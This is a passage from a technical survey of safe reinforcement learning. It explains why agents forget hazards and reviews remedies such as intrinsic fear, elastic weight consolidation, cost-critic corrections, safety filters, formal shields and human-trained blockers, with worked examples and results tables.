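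*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the size of a replay buffer as an effective half-life. That description fits a buffer that discards steps at random, which would lose half of its old falls after about 690,000 new steps. Most buffers discard the oldest steps first, so the falls from the agent's clumsy early training all disappear at about the same time.

### Why a table remembers and a larger penalty doesn't help

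A tabular learner has a separate entry for every action in every state, and the entry changes only when the agent tries that action there. On the lava grid, the low value for moving down stays low however long the agent keeps away. But the agent has to learn about each of the three moves into the lava separately, while a network can generalize from one to the others. Tables are also impossible for most interesting tasks because there are too many states. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has more than 10¹²⁰ possible states.

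The penalty affects the network only through batches that contain the hazard. If no batch does, a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Raising the penalty can at most make the estimate lower at first, so that it has farther to drift before the agent returns to the hazard.

Saunders and colleagues tried large penalties in two video games. In Pong, the penalty for moving the paddle into the forbidden zone exceeded the agent's best total score by 46 points. In Road Runner, the penalty for losing a life on the first level exceeded the best score by 15,000. No agent could have gained by accepting such a penalty, yet the rate of catastrophes did not appear to be falling to zero in either game. Their agents used a policy gradient method that updates after every 20 steps and has no replay buffer, so they retained information about earlier catastrophes only in the network's weights.

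### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues designed a game, Adventure Seeker, in which forgetting is easy to see. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1 and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step is s, so the player earns more higher up the hill, towards the right. Going past either end is a catastrophe and ends the episode.

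The solution is to move right below a single threshold and left above it. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 moves, with a total reward of about 37. A player who stays near 0.9 earns as much in 42 moves and can continue. The deep Q-network (DQN) soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into moving right everywhere. The reward encourages this because it always increases to the right within the safe region, and a network that has forgotten the falls can extrapolate that trend past the edge.

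In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives. The pole can fall to either side, and the cart can leave the screen on either side. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per step.

One remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, the fear model F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all of its states count as dangerous. The fear model trains on batches that are half danger states and half safe ones, however long ago the last catastrophe was. The danger buffer never discards anything, but it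 takes little memory because catastrophes are rare. Even 10,000 catastrophes with a radius of 20 would add only 200,000 states.

The fear model changes the target towards which Q-learning moves its estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the fear term also applies to steps that do not end in a catastrophe. Suppose a player on the hill drifts up to 0.96 after a long safe period. With λ = 40, which Lipton and colleagues used in this game, a fear estimate of 0.1 subtracts 4 from the target, far more than the 0.96 the player earns there. The Q-network can therefore relearn the danger from near misses.

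The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to change course. A radius of 5 was enough on the hill, where the agent can turn back at any point. In Cart-Pole, some agents with this radius survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have given the agent a more gradual warning. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20. They also increased the fear factor gradually from zero, because starting with a large value made training less stable.

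### How well intrinsic fear worked

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, these agents did far better than the plain DQN. In both environments, they still needed catastrophes to learn from, so the method reduces repeated accidents but doesn't prevent the first ones.

Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid hitting them, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and died less often than the plain DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved quickly. Freeway is weak evidence about forgetting because the DQN never had a good policy to forget. The fear term probably helped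 by giving the agent feedback before it had scored any points.

In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for air, the agent scored more but had about the same rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points. This is plausible with a fear factor of 0.5, because five steps through states to which the model assigns a danger probability of 1 subtract only 2.5 from the reward. So even an agent that remembers a hazard perfectly will enter it if the reward is high enough.

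A larger fear factor would make such trades less attractive, but it can also make the agent too cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. Let v(π) be the average reward per step, π* the best policy for the original task, and π_F the best policy with the fear penalty. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then

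$$v(\pi_F) \ge v(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. This is because the penalty lowers the score of π* by at most λε, and π_F scores at least as high as π* under the penalized reward because it is the best policy under that reward. Removing the penalty can only raise the score of π_F.

This result bounds the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes. The bound is uninformative if the best policy spends more than 2.5 per cent of its time in danger states, because it then exceeds the maximum reward. That could happen even on the hill, where the most rewarding place to stand is close to the edge. The theorem also assumes an accurate fear model. Because half of the model's training examples are dangerous, it will output about 0.5 for a state that is no more dangerous than average, even if the true risk is one in a thousand. A designer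 should therefore treat its output as a ranking of states rather than a probability. A second theorem covers errors in the model and shows that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples.

Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which was to keep the ordinary DQN and sample catastrophes more often. They saw no improvement, although they give no figures, and concluded that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone. Replaying the final step more often teaches the network that the last move was bad, but in Cart-Pole the useful correction comes many moves earlier. Sampling the whole approach to each catastrophe might work better, but they did not report testing this.

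Choosing λ by hand is another weakness. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead sets an upper limit on a learned fear signal and enforces it with a multiplier, as Lagrangian methods do for cost. It also penalizes crashes separately, heavily enough that any drive ending in a violation has a lower return than any safe drive.

### Telling forgetting from randomness

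An agent may keep hitting a hazard because it has forgotten the hazard or because it explores at random. Saunders and colleagues separated these two causes in Pong. They took an agent that had already mastered the game and added a filter that blocked catastrophic actions, so they could count attempts without allowing any catastrophes. The agent either sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one, and the researchers either left learning on or set the learning rate to zero. The table gives the attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

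| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Greedy, always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Turning learning off cut the attempts by three quarters when the agent chose at random and eliminated them when it chose greedily, so random choice explains the remaining 0.003. But removing randomness while the agent was learning made attempts more than six times as frequent. A greedy agent whose estimates have drifted may repeat the bad action every time, while a random one sometimes avoids it by luck. Saunders and colleagues also found that the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten long after the agent had mastered the game.

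The test shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts. The researchers interpret this as forgetting, but the test doesn't prove that the absence of hazard data was the reason. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks lose information during ordinary gradient updates even if the data always come from the same source. They measured this by training a network on its own predictions, which contain nothing new, and recording how much its behaviour changed on average. A learner using exact Bayesian inference would show no average change, but the networks they trained by gradient descent did.

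Sanati and colleagues also tracked forgetting in a DQN on the cart-pole task. Forgetting rose and fell with the network's prediction error, so it was greatest while the agent was taking in the most new information. Hazard checks are therefore especially useful after a sudden improvement or a change in the task. In other experiments, the networks that forgot least did not learn fastest. Preventing all change to the network would also prevent it from learning anything new.

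The Pong test can also diagnose other agents, provided they run in a simulator or behind a reliable filter. If the agent stops attempting hazardous actions when learning is turned off, the designer should look for ways to preserve knowledge of the hazard or lower the learning rate. If the attempts stop when the agent acts greedily, the exploration distribution is the problem. If they continue with both learning and exploration turned off, the learned policy itself leads to the hazard, either because the agent never learned to avoid it or because the reward makes it worthwhile.

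The designer should run this test on several frozen copies of the network, saved at different stages of training. The probability of the dangerous action swings between one in a billion and 0.3, so a copy saved at a good moment will look safe, while one saved an hour later may not. A check that takes less computation is to store a few hundred danger states and record, for every saved copy, how likely the policy is to take the dangerous action in each. This can reveal drift before the agent reaches the hazard again.

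### Forgetting when the task changes

Hazards can also drop out of the data when the agent's task changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated the sequence. A mug of coffee stood between the arm and its target, and throughout, the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

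A CPO agent's safety cost rose sharply when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. The first rise may only show that the agent had not yet learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already practised that task. An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), also found more forgetting with CPO than with a method designed to retain old skills.

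That method is *elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC. After each task, it saves the network's weights θ_i^old and estimates how much each one matters. While the agent learns the next task, EWC adds a penalty for changing the important weights:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

The importance F_i is the average squared effect that a small change in the weight has on the log-probability of the agent's actions. The parameter κ controls how strongly the method protects old skills. Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Their main version, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. They tested it on the arm and on a simulated running cheetah that had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs.

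| Method | Cheetah: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PID Lagrangian | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC avoided the jumps in cost when the task changed, but it completed only 14 per cent of the arm's tasks. An arm that rarely completes its task may also rarely come near the mug, so the low cost is not clear evidence of a better memory. The PID Lagrangian agent had an even lower cost and almost never succeeded. EWC alone made little difference to safety, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the cost penalty. The results varied widely between training runs.

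The cheetah has a similar problem because its only hazard is running too fast, so an agent that forgets how to run becomes safer. Coursey and colleagues report a forgetting score for the cheetah that measures lost reward, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent forgot the speed limit.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) may protect the wrong knowledge. Coursey and colleagues estimated each weight's importance from the last episode of a task, when a well-trained agent should be avoiding the hazard. Weights that matter only near the hazard may then look unimportant. Estimating importance on stored dangerous states would address this. Coursey and colleagues suggest combining protection for safety-related weights with a buffer for rehearsing dangerous situations, but have not tested this.

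A variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gave less protection to the weights behind costly actions, so that the agent could unlearn those actions more easily. The cheetah's total cost was 6,294, barely less than with ordinary EWC, so making unsafe behaviour easier to forget did not teach the agent to avoid it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines a related problem in language models, which can lose their safety training when developers later fine-tune them for something else.

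### Critics that underestimate cost

An agent can also return to a hazard that is still in its data if its critic gives too low a cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the way a constrained agent uses noisy estimates. When it is over budget, it looks for actions with a low estimated cost. Some of those really are cheap, and others only look cheap because of an error. For random errors ξ that average zero,

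$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q_c(s,a)+\xi_a\big)\Big] \le \min_{a} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each has an independent estimate that is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Both estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two averages 9. With four such actions, the lowest averages 8.25. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore makes costs look too low, the reverse of the maximization bias in Q-learning, which makes rewards look too high.

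The error can build up because the critic uses its estimate for the next state to update the present one. If taking the minimum lowers each estimate by 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total shortfall can approach 10, which is serious when the budget is 25. A Lagrangian method still responds when the agent exceeds the budget, because it adjusts its multiplier using the cost of real episodes. But the critic determines which actions the larger multiplier discourages, so the agent may move from one high-cost action to another whose cost the critic underestimates.

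Gao and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. Forgetting can make this bias worse, because a critic with few recent violations in its data has little to correct its errors.

Their remedy, MICE, remembers states that had a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, f(s), and finds the k most similar states in memory, s₁ to s_k. The extra cost is

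$$c^{\text{mem}}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\xi_0}{\lVert f(s)-f(s_i)\rVert^2 + \xi_0}}, \qquad \xi_0 = 0.001$$

With the usual k = 10, a state identical to ten remembered ones gets an extra cost of 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten, it gets 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it gets 0.1. MICE then normalizes these values and trains the cost critic towards

$$c + \beta\,c^{\text{mem}} + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

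MICE increases the weight β when the critic's estimates have been below the cost of sampled episodes and decreases it when they have been above.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. MICE broke the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Staying within the limit still allows some unsafe steps, because the limit applies to the total cost of an episode.

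A simpler correction is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. In tests, this reduced the bias but did not remove it, probably because the two critics tend to make similar errors. Adding a constant to every cost estimate also worked less well than raising estimates near known hazards, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

MICE is less convincing as a way to prevent forgetting, although Gao and colleagues say that it helps. Its memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of data collection, so a round without violations would add nothing to it. The formula for β also includes a factor of γⁿ, where n counts the updates. This factor ensures that the critic eventually converges to the true cost, but with γ = 0.99 it falls below 1 per cent after 460 updates. The danger buffer in intrinsic fear has neither limitation. A designer could combine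 a permanent buffer with the MICE correction, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

### Practising where the agent does badly

In a simulator, the designer can keep hazards in the data by starting episodes near them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, which chooses these starting points automatically. It stores states that look unfamiliar or that the network predicts badly. At regular intervals, it pauses training and runs many test episodes from each stored state to estimate the *regret*, the gap between the agent's current performance and the best performance recorded from similar states.

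For example, if an agent reaches the goal 40 per cent of the time from one state but has managed 90 per cent from a similar one, the regret is 0.5. If it also succeeds 40 per cent of the time in a narrow passage where the best result so far is 45 per cent, the regret is only 0.05, and more practice there would probably achieve little. One version of RARE starts more episodes from states with high regret. The other trains more often on stored steps from episodes that began in such states.

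Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, where a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall and its controls sometimes fail. On one map, the RARE agent reached the finish with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a plain DQN and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states without measuring how well the agent does there. In a grid world with moving obstacles, both versions of RARE found the goal, but the DQN never did. The averages leave out agents that never reached the goal.

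These tests measure final performance, so they don't show whether RARE prevents agents from forgetting hazards. The method does address the cause of forgetting, because when performance drops in a state, that state's regret rises and the agent practises from it more. RARE also keeps training the agent from the normal starting points so that it doesn't forget the original task. The share of training that starts from stored states rises from about 20 to 80 per cent as the agent gets better at that task.

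The tests between training stages can take more episodes than the training itself. A standard bound requires about 740 episodes per state to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. For 150 stored states, that is more than 100,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 training episodes between evaluations. Methods that stop sampling early can reduce the number, as can testing only the states closest to a serious hazard.

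Gros and colleagues call their approach risk-confronting because the agent deliberately practises where it is likely to fail. This is sensible if crashes are simulated. With a real robot, it would increase the harm during training, and someone would have to return the robot to each dangerous position. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when unsafe states are impractical to collect. For a real robot, those data could come from a simulator or logs of past accidents, and the designer could keep them permanently so that later safe experience never replaces them.

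## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions before they happen

A filter between the agent and the environment checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or corrects unsafe ones. It can prevent even the first accident, whereas an agent that relies on a memory of past accidents must have a few before it can avoid repeating them. However, the designer has to give the filter knowledge of the hazard in advance, and the filter's corrections change the data the agent learns from.

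### Mask, replace or project

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they change the agent's action. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action if the agent chooses an unsafe one. *Projection* does the same, but always uses the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

Suppose a robot can set its speed anywhere from −1 to 1, and any speed above 0.5 would cause a collision. If the agent proposes 0.8, projection reduces it to 0.5. Replacement might stop the robot, or pick a random speed between −1 and 0.5. Masking would have prevented the agent from proposing 0.8.

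For a short list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. If φ(s, a) is 1 for actions that pass the safety check and 0 for the rest, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \varphi(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

An agent in the cell above the lava might move right with probability 0.4 and in each other direction with probability 0.2. After masking removes "down", it would move right with probability 0.5 and up or left with probability 0.25 each. Projection makes little sense on the grid because no move is closer to "down" than any other.

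Masking, replacement and projection all need a safety check that accepts only actions in the feasible zone, meaning actions that always leave the agent a safe next move. Masking needs the complete set of safe actions, so a game with 18 possible actions requires 18 checks per step. Replacement can work with one check and one action known to be safe. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and constraints simple enough to solve before the next step.

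The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. If it rejects too many safe actions, the agent can do only trivial things. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

The choice of filter also changes the exploration distribution. If the robot's proposed speeds have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31 per cent of them exceed the limit of 0.5. Projection changes all of these to 0.5, so the robot moves at the limit almost a third of the time. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe speeds instead. This gives the agent more varied data but makes its behaviour less purposeful.

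### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a projection filter for systems with a measurable safety signal, such as the temperature in a data centre. The signal c̄(s) must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network g(s) estimates how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action, which gives a prediction for the next state:

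$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The prediction can depend on the state in complicated ways, but it is linear in the action, so the nearest safe action has a simple formula. If μ is the proposed action, the filter has to solve

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

Adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg. If the proposed action already respects the limit, λ is zero and the action stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. Substituting a = μ − λg into c̄ + gᵀa = C and solving for λ covers both cases:

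$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda\,g(s)$$

Suppose the agent proposes an action of 0.8, the sensitivity is 2, the current signal is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5. The predicted signal is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1, which is 0.6 above the limit. The multiplier is 0.6 / 2² = 0.15, so the filter subtracts 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 and executes 0.5. The predicted signal is then 1.5.

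With more than one control, the filter makes the largest change to the control that has the most effect. If a second control has a sensitivity of 1 and the agent proposes (0.8, 0), the corrected action is (0.56, −0.12).

The corrected action can still be unsafe if the prediction is wrong. If the true sensitivity in the first example is 2.5, an action of 0.5 raises the signal to 1.75. A designer can allow for such errors by setting C below the real limit. The formula also assumes that only one limit at a time requires a correction. With several limits, the filter calculates a multiplier for each and applies the largest correction, which may not be enough in a corner between two walls. Dalal and colleagues report no problems near corners in their tests.

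They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity to follow a moving target, in one dimension or three. In the other two, it controlled a spaceship's engines to steer it to a target between walls. The spaceship has inertia, so a single last-moment correction may not stop it. The layer therefore began to intervene 0.05 from the wall, in a corridor of width 1. In the ball tasks, it began 0.1 from the edge of a region of the same width.

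Dalal and colleagues used DDPG, a learning algorithm that trains a network to output an action directly. With the safety layer, the agent had no violations in any of ten runs on any task. Without the layer, they tried penalizing the agent near the walls, at six distances, and a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation at every setting. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The others returned to the start each time they touched a wall and rarely got far enough to earn a reward.

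The count of zero excludes any violations that occurred while collecting the data used to build the filter. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended at the time limit or at a violation. On a real machine, a designer would need existing logs or a backup controller that steps in before the true limit. Holding one random action for a whole episode produced more accurate predictions than choosing a new one at every step, but a less effective filter. Low prediction error on the logs is therefore not enough to show that a filter is ready.

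Later filters use more complex models. Solving for the nearest safe action at every step is slow when there are many controls, so *FAITH* (2026) trains a critic to judge which actions are safe and a second network to output the corrected action. Errors in either network can therefore lead to violations of the safety constraint.

The nearest safe action may also be a poor one for the task. If a robot is heading straight for a wall, the nearest safe action may be to slow down, even though a sharp turn would take it around the wall. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that ordinary projection ignores how the chosen action affects long-term performance. A filter could instead choose the safe action with the highest Q-value, but finding that action is generally a much harder optimization problem.

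### Shields built from formal models

A *shield* is a filter that the designer derives from a model of the environment and a precise statement of what must never happen. For a small grid, the calculation works backwards from the hazard. It starts with S₀, all the cells that are not lava, and repeatedly removes cells from which no move is certain to stay in the set:

$$S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } S_k \,\}$$

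Once no more states can be removed, the shield permits only moves that are certain to lead to a state in the remaining set. On the icy version of the lava grid, the first round removes the icy cell, so the shield blocks the step onto it.

Krasowski and colleagues describe an early shield, developed by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, that could enforce rules about sequences of events as well as forbidden places. The designer wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and a program converted them into a state machine. The agent submitted a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none on the list was safe. The method suits only small problems, because the work of preparing the shield grows exponentially with the number of states.

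For machines with continuous motion, one safety check is a *predictive filter*, which accepts an action only if it can find a sequence of further actions that brings the system to a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the search fails at a later step, the filter continues with the last plan it found. Other methods compute every state the system could reach. One of these, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, becomes infeasible above about four state variables, and even a drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six.

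The guarantee covers every step of training, including the first, but it holds only under several assumptions. The agent must start in a state from which it can stay safe. The model must include everything the real system might do, with known bounds on disturbances. Sensors must report the state within known error bounds. The written rule must match what the designer meant by safe.

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops from 10 metres per second in 10 metres, so a shield that assumes this rate can allow that speed 12 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs almost 17 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 5 metres per second. The shield's safety proof is still correct, but it applies only when the car can brake at the assumed rate. If the designer assumes the wet-road rate everywhere, the proof applies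 in both conditions, but the car has to drive more slowly in dry weather.

Some shields check the model while they run. Krasowski and colleagues describe two by Fulton and Platzer for a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. One monitor checks each action, and another checks whether recent motion fits the model. The 2018 version is safe if the initial model is correct. The 2019 version starts with several models and requires at least one to be correct at all times.

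Many designers also limit what counts as a violation. In traffic, no shield can prevent another driver from hitting a stationary car, so the proof may cover only accidents that the agent causes. The total collision count could then be above zero even though the shield worked as specified.

### Human blocking and the classifier that takes over

If nobody can define a hazard but a person can recognize it, that person can screen the agent's actions. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games. A researcher watched a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, blocked every catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

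The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, on the recorded decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so they set a low threshold for blocking. A designer can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many safe actions, then raise it until the agent can learn.

The catastrophes included entering the forbidden zone in Pong, losing lives in Road Runner, and shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and later the Blocker blocked unsafe actions, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

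In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent still found ways of dying that the Blocker did not recognize. An earlier version of the Blocker had let through 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the rate by a factor of 20. A few wrong labels can therefore matter more than the size of the training set.

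Ordinary accuracy tests are a weak guide to a Blocker's safety. A Blocker that catches all 30 catastrophes in a held-out set could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes as it learned, at a rate that would produce about 120 attempts in 10,000 episodes. A Blocker that missed 1 per cent of them would let about one through. The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, so it reaches situations that the Blocker's training data do not cover.

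The Pong Blocker transferred well to agents with other network designs and learning algorithms. It stopped every catastrophe, even with an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Pong's hazard is simple and visible, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

The main obstacle is the labour. The time a person must spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

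where t_human is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

A person needs far longer to train a Blocker on a careful agent than on a clumsy one. Training also takes longer when the hazard appears late in the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take at least a year. They suggest starting with an agent that seeks out catastrophes while the person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous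 or unfamiliar region. The second option relies on a program to decide when to call the person, and that program must not miss new hazards either.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

After a filter corrects an action, the learner can record either the proposed action or the executed one in its training data. Suppose the agent on the lava grid proposes moving down and the filter moves it right instead. If the learner records the proposed action, it stores moving down as a step that leads one cell to the right at no cost. The Q-value of moving down then rises to 0.98, the same as for moving right. That value is accurate as long as the filter is on, but the agent has learned nothing about the lava.

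If the learner records the executed action, its data about moving right are correct, but it never updates the value of moving down. An agent whose initial estimate for that move is too high will keep proposing it. A third option is to record the proposed action with a penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the value of moving down settles at 0.88 and the agent learns to prefer moving right. The learner can also store both versions, with the penalty only on the proposed action.

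Executed actions suit off-policy methods better than on-policy ones, because the filter chose some of them and the current policy did not.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated drone that could move only in a vertical plane and had to hover in place. All the filters used the same set of safe states, and each combination had ten training runs. The table gives average rewards in test episodes, where values closer to zero are better. The percentages show the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

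| Filter and recorded action | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement, proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Random replacement, executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
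| Projection, proposed | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) |

None of the filtered agents broke the safety constraint. PPO, which is on-policy, did badly when it learned from executed actions and relied on the filter for at least two thirds of its steps. TD3, which is off-policy, did slightly better with executed actions than with proposed ones. Adding a penalty helped PPO most with discrete actions, where it cut the corrections made by projection from 46 to 2 per cent. The penalty made little difference to TD3.

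On average across five learning algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, and recording the proposed action with a penalty was the best of the four options. The filters often improved learning as well as safety. Without a filter, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of about 0.95 and very low rewards, even after training.

The ranking of methods is less certain. Many of the standard deviations were around 0.1, and masking was best for TD3 but among the worst for continuous PPO. In a hovering task, the safe region surrounds the goal, so a filter that moves the drone towards the safe region also moves it towards the goal.

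Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement was the easiest method to implement for continuous actions. In their tests, small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. Each projection also placed the drone at the edge of the safe set, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with almost no safe actions. They recommend projection mainly to designers who already have the necessary constraints from an existing controller.

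### When many proposals become one action

In the worked example of the safety layer, the filter turns every proposal between 0.5 and 1 into 0.5, so all of these proposals lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A critic that learns the values of proposed actions learns the same value for everything between 0.5 and 1, so an agent that proposes 0.8 gets no gradient toward a better action such as 0.3.

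*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Cart-Pole example in which aliasing stopped learning. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

The effect depends on whether the designer puts the filter in the environment or in the policy. If it is in the environment, the critic learns the values of proposed actions and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If it is in the policy, the critic learns only about safe actions, and the training code calculates how each change in the proposal would change the corrected action. For a single linear limit, that relation is

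$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu} = I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

whenever the filter intervenes. With one control, the right-hand side is zero, so nothing the critic has learned reaches the policy. With several, the policy can learn to move along the limit but not away from it.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. The two designs also produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from the policy and use a critic that estimates only the value of states. They differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and learns from the critic's gradient. A filter in the environment harms TD3 less, because a learned critic is never perfectly flat and its errors often leave a gradient the policy can use.

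The experimental results matched this analysis. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 on a pendulum, a drone, a building's energy system and a robot that had to steer around obstacles, with seven runs for each method. On the pendulum, the two designs performed about equally well. On the other three tasks, the filter in the environment clearly performed better, partly because several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

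The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\,\lVert \mu - a^*\rVert^2$$

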